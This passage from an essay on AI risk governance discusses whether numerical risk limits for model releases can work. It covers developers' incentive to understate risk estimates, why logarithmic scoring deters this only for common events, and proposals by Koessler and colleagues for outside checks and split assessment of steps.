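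The most serious objection seems to be the incentive to report low numbers. A company that must delay a release if its estimate exceeds a limit has a strong reason to find a lower estimate, and the uncertainty leaves plenty of room for one. Scoring discourages this only for common events. If a developer believes the chance of a break-in is 20% but publishes 2%, its expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If it believes the chance of billion-dollar damage is 0.05% but publishes 0.005%, the expected penalty rises by only 0.0007.

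Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more varied outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single assessor produces the total. This makes manipulation harder, but assessors who work separately may miss the connections between steps. Someone therefore has to tell each assessor exactly what to assume about the earlier steps.

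Numerical risk limits seem worth using if exceeding one triggers an outside review or a notice to the regulator, but staying below one does not automatically approve a release. A developer would then gain less from understating its estimate, and an honest error of a factor of two would not by itself determine whether the release goes ahead. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar role for such limits.
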